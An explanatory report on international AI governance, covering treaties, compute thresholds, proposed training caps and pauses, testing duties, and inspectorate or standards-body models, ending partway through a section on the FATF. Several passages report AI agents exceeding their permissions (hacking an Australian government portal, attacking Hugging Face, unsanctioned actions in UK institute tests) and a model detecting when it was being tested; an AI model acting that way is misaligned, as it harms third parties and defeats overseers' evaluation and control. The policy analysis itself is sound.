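# International guardrails for advanced AI: how they would work and how to tell whether they are working

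## What an international AI guardrail is, and which ones exist

An international AI guardrail is a rule that several countries share on developing or using advanced artificial intelligence, together with the arrangements that make it work. Governments agreed their first common text on AI in 2019. Since then they have added further recommendations, a treaty, a United Nations panel of scientists and a network of government testing institutes, but very little of this is binding. In 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computer systems, dozens of leaders asked for more guardrails.

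A guardrail has five parts: a rule, a body that runs it, a way to check compliance, a consequence for breaking it and a procedure for revising it. Suppose several countries adopted a rule that no company may release a model above a certain size until an outside examiner has tested it. Some office would have to receive the companies' declarations and decide what counts as a test. Inspectors would need a way to find large models that nobody had declared. A company or country caught breaking the rule would have to lose something, such as access to the other countries' markets. Because a size that looks enormous one year is ordinary a few years later, the countries would also need a way to change the threshold without renegotiating the whole agreement.

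Arrangements with only some of these parts are common and can be useful. A recommendation may shape national laws even if nobody checks whether governments follow it. But a government deciding whether to restrain its own companies will want to know whether its rivals are restraining theirs, which requires checks.

### Frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. Which models qualify changes as AI improves, so the term is hard to write into law. Legislators therefore look for something measurable, usually compute, which is the amount of computing work used to train or run a model.

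A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. It is measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold for a frontier model at more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Outside estimates of training compute put both Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada below it.

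A threshold counts total work, while a data centre has a speed. To compare data centres that use different chips, analysts convert their hardware into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The two measures connect through a simple product:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running

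An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real training runs reach only part of that speed. At an assumed 40 percent, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, and a site with 100,000 would need about 29. An inspector who knows the size of a data centre can therefore estimate how soon it could reach that threshold without examining the model. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a worse indicator of danger.

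### Why one country's rules may not be enough

Developers in the United States and China build most of the strongest models, but people everywhere face the risks. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. A developer's choices about training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, but people can then generate it wherever the model is available. Agents that act on their own also pose risks across borders. *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into websites including an Australian government portal. Australia had no frontier developer of its own to which a law on testing before release could have applied.

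The country that first regulates a model can also lose control of it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, anyone can copy them and remove the safety training, and nobody can recall the copies. Haggard and McKinney (2026) argue in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* that the choice between open and closed release determines which safeguards a government can enforce, and against whom.

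The best argument that national law might be enough is that a country with a large market can regulate companies abroad. South Korea's Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence, in force since January 2026, covers foreign systems that affect the Korean market and requires major foreign developers to appoint an agent in the country. Schwab and colleagues set out both sides of the dispute over how far such laws change behaviour elsewhere. European data-protection law spread because firms had to rebuild their data systems to comply and then had no reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. An AI company, however, can sell the same model everywhere and write the full set of safety documents only for European customers, since the paperwork costs little compared with building the model. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and making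 a separate model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code may end up following it worldwide. A national rule is therefore more likely to have effects abroad if it requires changes to the model than if it only requires reports.

Governments also fear slowing down alone. Robert Trager, who works on international AI governance at Oxford, describes this fear in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), the Greek edition of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. The United States and China each seem to believe they must outpace the other to become the dominant military and economic power, and Trager sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between them on the pace of development. Each government might prefer that both be careful rather than neither, yet still refuse to be careful alone. National law cannot solve this problem because each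 government needs assurance about what the other will do.

### The instruments in place at the end of 2026

| Instrument | Legally binding? | Whom it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Yes, once in force | States and the EU, if they ratify | Not in force; one ratification of the five it needs |
| OECD Recommendation on AI (2019, since revised) | No | 38 member governments and eight others | Operating |
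| G20 AI recommendation | No | G20 governments | Operating |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | No | 193 states | Operating |
| G7 Hiroshima Process principles and code of conduct (2023) | No | Developers of the most advanced systems | Operating |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No | UN member states | Operating |
| International AI Safety Report | No | Governments and the public | Appears periodically |
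| Network of government AI safety institutes | No | The institutes that take part | Operating |
| China's World AI Cooperation Organization | Unsettled | Any country that joins | Proposed in 2025 |

The Council of Europe's convention is the only worldwide instrument in this list that is legally a treaty. The Council is a human rights organisation of European states, separate from the European Union, and it opened the convention to countries outside Europe. Parties would have to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. A Council of Europe leaflet includes "all G7 members" among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy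 are covered only by the EU's signature.

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and in October it was still the only signatory to have done so. Five signatories must ratify, at least three of them member states of the Council, according to an earlier Council of Europe release. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state. If four others, three of them member states, had ratified on 15 December 2026, the convention would have come into force on 1 April 2027.

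Until then, signatories have a weaker obligation. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, notes that the general law of treaties requires them to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose. The article also reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty in form that for now works mostly as a signal of support. Ratification can require a vote in parliament and new domestic legislation. Governments may also be wary of entry into force, when a Conference of the Parties would begin to interpret the text and monitor how countries carry it out. The Conference would not be a court and could not impose sanctions, so even a convention in force would have a rule, a body and some monitoring, but almost no consequences for breaking the rule.

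How the convention affects AI companies would also vary by country. Each party chooses how to meet its duty regarding private firms that are not acting for the state. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors directly. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its AI Act, which already binds companies selling into its market and comes closer than anything in the table to a working guardrail that several countries share.

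The recommendations are older and less demanding. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its recommendation in 2019, based on principles such as transparency and accountability. The G20 based its own recommendation on the OECD's, and UNESCO's followed in 2021. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these as political commitments that place no direct legal obligation on states or organisations. Of the 13 documents it collects from European and international bodies, published between 2018 and 2025, only the EU AI Act is a regulation. The G7's Hiroshima Process instead targets advanced AI. It produced guiding principles and a code of conduct that developers follow voluntarily, according to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review*.

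Several other arrangements produce knowledge but do not set rules. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members (DENIC, *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026*, 2026). On 21 September 2026 it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). Governments can discuss the panel's findings at the accompanying Global Dialogue. Outside the UN, experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio review the evidence in the International AI Safety Report.

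The safety institutes are government teams that test AI models, and they cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Testing is a large part of checking compliance. However, Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its findings. In most places, an institute can tell its government that a model is dangerous, but another body decides whether to act.

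### What the governments say they want

The Trump administration opposes international rules for AI. At the UN on 22 September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern the technology. On 19 November, at the Shenzhen summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, he said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). SI, for super intelligence, is his administration's term for AI. Hürriyet Daily News reports that he opposes international governance because it could hold the United States back in its race with China. In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" and said that its "bad elements" needed careful management. His objection is to international rules, but his administration also prefers voluntary measures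 at home. A June 2026 White House order on the security of frontier models relies on voluntary engagement with developers.

The United States does make agreements about AI when they protect its position. Four days before the speech, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, the declaration concerns the protection of sensitive technologies and supply chains. The United States also has an unwritten understanding with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Outsiders therefore have no published text against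 which to check either country's conduct.

China publicly favours an international AI body. At the APEC summit on 1 November 2025, Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to a Reuters report published by Newsmax as *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its seat. Xi's remarks are about sharing the technology and do not commit China to holding back its own developers. Trager writes that Beijing and Washington have both made only weak attempts to cooperate on safety, and that mutual distrust has overshadowed their talks.

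The EU has gone furthest in regulating AI by law, but it has recently slowed down. When it ratified the Council of Europe convention in May 2026, it declared that it "will apply the principles and obligations" to private companies through the AI Act. Two months later, an amending law postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 because the standards and tools for showing compliance were not ready. The amendment left the rules for general-purpose models unchanged, as Haggard and McKinney note.

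Britain has contributed more through technical work than through commitments to binding rules. It signed the convention on the opening day, 5 September 2024, but had not ratified it two years later. Haggard and McKinney judge that the UK AI Security Institute leads the science of model evaluation. In July 2026 the institute reported that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during its own tests, with nineteen such events across ten runs.

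### Countries that build no frontier models

Most governments have to deal with models trained by foreign companies that they can neither license nor tax. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They looked for four kinds of provision: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions cover how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement has to wait until someone misuses it.

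Some of these governments want more than they can legislate alone. On 21 September 2026, 22 governments led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre. By mid-October more than 30 governments had signed, most of them European, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). They call for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and incident reporting, and they want to explore a new institution that could verify compliance and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. On paper, this comes close to the five parts of a guardrail, but the declaration is not binding.

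Poorer countries have had less say. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its convention. Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income, and none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Even so, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers that Schwab and colleagues found.

Whether such laws can matter is disputed. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose case Schwab and colleagues set out to test, argues that countries without a frontier developer cannot constrain the companies that have one, that trying is now counterproductive, and that these governments should focus on how people use AI within their borders. Schwab and colleagues accept that such countries, acting alone, cannot write treaties that bind the leading laboratories. They argue that these countries can still close gaps in their own law before any international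 agreement on which capabilities to prohibit, and can build what such an agreement would need, including evaluation bodies and reporting channels. Much of that work remains. By their count, eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas, and only five have more than one in every area.

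## What the rules would require or forbid

Proposals for an international agreement range from a ban on most large-scale training to a duty to let outsiders test a model before its release. Even among proposals for a fixed limit on training, the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest.

### A halt before superintelligence

The strictest detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think companies will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need the coalition's approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and the coalition would monitor those runs. Smaller runs would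 need no permission.

A second rule would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 40 percent of peak speed, sixteen H100s would need about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore train small models, but a forbidden run would take too long to be useful.

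The plan would also ban some research, which Scher and colleagues concede is "normally a bad idea". A model's ability depends on its algorithms as well as on compute, so if only compute were limited, developers could still build more capable models by improving their algorithms. The ban would cover work towards more capable general models and work that could defeat the monitoring. Specialised applications such as self-driving cars would stay legal.

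Scher and colleagues argue for a halt before a dangerous model exists, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Once somebody has trained one, governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as the few who can train it. They want the halt to be global and to last for decades if necessary, until researchers have a long record of solving safety problems. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. They accept that no government is ready to sign and suggest starting with transparency measures.

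### Caps with licences

Other proposals would let developers go further before a ban applies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that would stop training above a set amount of compute by controlling who can obtain and use advanced chips. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre) would require developers to get a license above one threshold and forbid them to proceed above a higher one.

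*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the numerical limits. Some apply to the total computation in a training run and others to the speed of a cluster, a group of connected chips.

| Proposal | Forbids training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Forbids clusters above | Licenses or monitors clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | 10²² operations | Not specified | 16 H100-equivalents |
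| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ operations per second | 10¹⁷ operations per second |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

Sources differ on how to treat the 10²⁵ figure in the second row. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe it as a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny and say regulatory proposals often cite it. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, classes it as a strict limit.

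Limits on a cluster's computing speed give inspectors time. The ceiling in *A Narrow Path* is equal to about 10,000 H100s, and a cluster running continuously at that speed would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ operations. The ceiling in *Keep the Future Human* is ten times higher, so the same run would take less than four months.

Developers publish little about training compute, so confident estimates exist for only some models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The limit they propose would have forbidden both. Each used less than 10²⁵, so the other three proposals' limits on total training compute would have allowed them. The speed thresholds might still have applied. *Keep the Future Human* begins to require a licence at 1,000 H100s.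 A cluster of that size, running at 40 percent of peak speed, would have needed almost four months to train DeepSeek-R1. Finishing sooner would have required a larger cluster and therefore a licence.

The proposed thresholds have also changed. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. Miotti and a co-author proposed the lowest in 2023. Two years later, *A Narrow Path* proposed requiring a licence only at 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. Each figure probably reflects how cautious its proposers are and how much of the existing industry they are willing to stop.

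Some authors would allow one exception above the threshold. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty reserves training above 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory, which would also do safety research, and forbids all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. In 2023, Miotti and a co-author proposed a similar consortium.

### A pause that depends on test results

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty with no fixed upper limit. Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable. *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers themselves pause whenever a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

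Both schemes depend on tests that are still unreliable. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute, which says evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe. They also report the researcher Righetti's argument that a low score is stronger evidence than a high one. A model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably would not help someone make a biological weapon, but a model that answers them well might not help either. Righetti wants tests that would persuade a sceptical minister, such as a randomised trial of whether people without training get further with the model than without it.

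Because test results are often inconclusive, a treaty has to settle who bears the burden of proof. If the institutes must prove danger, a model with unclear results can be released. Miotti and a co-author proposed in 2023 that developers should have to prove safety instead, which would hold the same model back. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half of the time that it was in a test, and the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway in 2026. A treaty that put the burden on developers would have blocked the release.

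### Agreed limits on pace

In 2026, people at AI companies began to ask for a slowdown, though most did not ask for a halt. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. Automated AI development means using AI to build better AI. The letter does not propose a limit on the pace of development. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

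Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has gone into more detail. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
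3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei gives two reasons for the change. AI has begun to speed up AI research, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed what a badly behaved swarm can do. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over computers across the whole internet. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He now argues that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

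The second step may break competition law because competitors would be jointly agreeing to delay their products. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes one leading company as saying it expects it would slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. The article argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages this kind of cooperation.

The third step faces opposition from the two governments that matter most. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and supports tighter restrictions on chip exports, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Trump also rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered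 the Hardest Test* reports both reactions. Asking China to slow down while restricting its access to chips makes agreement harder, even if each policy is reasonable by itself.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a possible American law. Its most specific rule would bar a much more capable new model from helping to build later frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and would let a qualified agency extend the wait. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds of self-improvement a year, however quickly each round went. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow about 26 rounds a year. That is a weak limit, though Amodei argues that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

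Amodei proposes a separate rule to govern the overall pace of progress. It would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than cap compute. A qualified agency would set the thresholds. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no values for them. Without those values, nobody can work out which existing models the rule would have stopped.

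### Bans on uses and shared testing

Milder rules forbid particular uses of AI without restricting training. Amodei suggested in June 2026 that a government could forbid the use of fully autonomous weapons inside a country, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi that humans must take part in military decisions is also a rule of this type. Use bans suit harms that a person chooses to cause, but they do little about agents that attack a system nobody told them to attack.

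Shared testing duties would require every frontier developer to submit its models to outside examination. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) summarises Amodei's version from June, in which third parties would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's accompanying plan would also require a published safety framework, a risk report at least every six months and notice of serious security incidents within 15 days. An agency would rate and assign evaluators so that companies could not choose lenient ones.

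Anthropic wrote these duties for the United States, but other countries could adopt them too. The declaration led by Finland and Norway already includes mandatory testing among its demands. OpenAI also says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately decide on safeguards (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Supporters of a halt think testing before release comes too late. Amadori, who works at the campaign group ControlAI, objects that the June plan restricts deployment when it should restrict development worldwide. Before releasing a dangerous model, a company can use it internally for months, including to build the next one. Amodei's November proposals partly answer this objection. They would require companies to assess risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, and regulators could block either step.

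It is unclear whether such duties would change much. The blogger TheZvi supports them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but doubts that lawmakers could write a risk-report requirement that a reluctant company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own.

### Why compute is the trigger, and why it weakens

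Most of these proposals use compute to decide which developers a rule covers, even when other criteria determine what happens next. More training compute tends to produce more capable models. Compute also depends on specialised chips from a few suppliers, so governments can measure it and restrict access to it. A government can apply a compute limit before training begins, when there is no model to test. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that people test only for dangers somebody has thought of.

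The alternatives to compute are harder to measure or monitor. Scholefield and colleagues list a model's design, the quality of its training data, its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and its expected abilities. Data quality has no standard measure, and developers cannot reliably predict abilities. The number of parameters is easy to state, but it rises with compute and is harder to monitor.

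Critics answer that the link between compute and ability is an observed pattern that could fail. They also disagree about what to count. Some would count only the main training run, while others would add the later training that refines a model or the compute used to run it. The compute used to run models has become more important since OpenAI's o-series, whose models improve their answers by doing more computation when responding, and a limit on training does not count that computation.

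A bigger problem is that algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If training a certain model takes C₀ operations today, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ ÷ 3ᵗ

Suppose 10²⁴ operations is the point at which models become dangerous. After four years, an equally dangerous model would need about 1.2 × 10²² operations. A few months later, it would need fewer than 10²², and a developer could train it under the plan by Scher and colleagues without telling anyone. Licences in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* have the same weakness, since they also start at one hundredth of the cap. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

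The usual answer is to revise the threshold often. Miotti and a co-author suggested in 2023 that governments review it at least once a year in Geneva, and other researchers want reviews every couple of months. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the threshold when tests show that a model has reached a known level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. But each reduction brings more developers under the rule and makes violations harder to detect, because smaller data centres are easier to hide. Scher and colleagues intend their ban on research to slow the decline in the compute needed.

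Anthropic's June plan calls for reviewing the criteria every year and eventually replacing compute thresholds with capability thresholds. But capability thresholds need reliable tests, and as Astra showed, testers may be unable to say whether a model is safe. For now, the conditional treaty seems to make the best use of both compute and capability. Compute determines which developers must undergo audits, and the audit results determine what they may do.

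### What a limit on training cannot reach

A limit on training does not restrict models that already exist. The problem is most serious for open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download. If a treaty limiting training to 10²⁴ operations came into force tomorrow, nobody could legally train equivalent models, but everyone with a copy could keep running the existing ones.

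People could also modify the copies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Scher and colleagues would forbid post-training (further training that adapts a finished model) above 10²³ operations. This would restrict large improvements, but the 16 chips that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility can perform 10²² operations in about 18 days, and removing a model's safety training takes far fewer. Controlling what people run on their own computers would require much more intrusive surveillance than watching large data centres.

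A rule on publishing weights therefore has to apply before a dangerous model comes out. Once its weights are public, governments can only strengthen their defences, for example by fixing vulnerable software or controlling the materials for biological weapons. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would be enough, since some attacks may stay cheaper to launch than to stop, and others may come before defenders have caught up.

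### The case against strict rules

A halt would give up real benefits. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, mention cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. 80,000 Hours replies that people could keep using today's models, which have barely begun to change science and medicine. That is a good answer to the fear that a halt would switch off existing services, but it does not cover treatments that only a more capable model could find. Over several decades, those treatments could save a very large number of lives.

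Strict rules may also protect the companies already in the lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports this criticism from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He argues, without data, that rules for frontier developers suit firms that can afford many lawyers and let them keep others out. Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, but a start-up trying to reach the frontier would still have to meet its requirements. Under a flat cap, companies that had already trained models above the limit could keep selling them, while newcomers could not train models to match them. The leaders could not improve their models beyond the cap either. Scher and colleagues count the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

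Le Pogam also asks who would control the regulators. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Limiting the authorities' powers and sharing control among several countries would reduce the danger of abuse but slow enforcement.

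Poorer countries would have particular reasons to object. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and other countries would join later, if at all. Governments that never took part in the race would have to accept limits that the two leading countries had negotiated. A university anywhere with 17 H100s would have to put them in a monitored facility, but a country with few data centres might not have one. Scher and colleagues offer poorer countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would allow sanctions if persuasion fails. The offer would be more convincing if the agreement guaranteed a certain amount of computing power, but their summary of the plan includes no such guarantee.

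The main disagreement is over whether the danger justifies any such rules. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences in which 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These estimates of the danger are personal judgements, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Fist and Khan respond to the uncertainty by recommending preparations that would have little downside if the fears proved exaggerated.

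Amodei takes the danger seriously but calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable" because he wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes careful companies can build it safely. TheZvi replies that the first reason applies only to a pause that China does not join, and asks Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei is confident that Anthropic can build such systems safely, or that it would notice in time if it could not.

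Even someone who accepts the 10 percent figure needs to know how much a halt would reduce it. Scher and colleagues concede that a government might train a superintelligence in secret while the others complied. Leaders who suspected this would have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build their own.

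## Which body would run them

Most proposals for a body to run these rules copy an existing one, usually the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites, or the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and names the countries that don't meet them. Others involve only a panel of scientists or an arrangement between the United States and China. The table describes a normal year at each kind of body if governments adapted it to AI.

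| Body | Who sits on it | What it receives | What it decides | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Member governments, with a staff of inspectors | Declarations of data centres, chips and training runs, and the inspectors' findings | Whether a country's declarations are true | A public finding of breach, which it passes to a body that can impose sanctions |
| Standards body | Officials from member governments | Countries' laws and evidence of how regulators apply them | What the standards require and which countries meet them | A listing, after which members restrict trade |
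| Scientific panel | Scientists | Published research and whatever companies volunteer | What the evidence supports | Nothing |
| US–China arrangement | Officials of the two governments | The information each side agrees to share | Whether an agreed warning sign has appeared | Nothing, though either side can stop complying |

### An inspectorate like the IAEA

Governments set up the IAEA in 1957, and it policed civilian nuclear energy even while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Countries report what nuclear material they hold and where. Inspectors visit the sites, measure the material and check the agency's seals and cameras. A board of 35 governments considers the results. If the board decides that a country has broken its commitments, it reports the country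 to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions.

An AI inspectorate would compare declared chips and training runs with what its staff found in data centres. It would have the best chance of catching a government that trained a model in secret, because its inspectors would not have to rely on what that government disclosed. They could still miss an undeclared site, as the IAEA did in Iraq before 1991.

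The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges most of its members to accept IAEA inspections. But it lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons, and those five choose which of their civilian sites inspectors may visit. An AI inspectorate would instead have to begin with the United States and China, because their companies train most of the strongest models.

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the FATF's risk group and ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks nuclear arms control is the wrong comparison for AI. Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, argues that nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities and verifiable tests, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure all over the world. This is a strong objection to inspecting everyone who runs a model, but a weaker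 one to inspecting frontier training, which still takes very large data centres.

Governments would have fewer places to inspect if they allowed only one frontier developer and owned it jointly. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare such a monopoly with a regime based on verification and with one that tries to stop the technology from spreading. They find that a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring but might require countries to give up some sovereignty, and they think it is too soon to say which of the three is most feasible.

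António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, backed the idea of a world AI agency in 2023. By March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the search for a single institution had faded because the problems were too varied and the politics too complicated, and many people expected several overlapping bodies instead. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* makes a similar case against one broad agency inside the UN, because UN members have different political values. An agency that dealt only with frontier training would partly avoid this objection because its members would not need to agree about privacy or bias. Sam Altman of OpenAI revived the idea of a world agency in February 2026, when he said that the world may need "something like an IAEA" that could respond rapidly to change (Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*).

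### A standards body like the FATF

As Trager recounts, the G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has no treaty and no inspectors. Officials from its member governments agree on standards, and each country writes them into its own law. Experts from other countries then rate those laws and, separately, how well the laws and the regulators who apply them stop money laundering.

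The FATF may put a country that does badly on one of two public lists. The grey list is for governments that have promised to correct their failings by an agreed date. The black list is for the most serious cases, and the FATF requires its members to apply extra scrutiny to transactions involving those countries.

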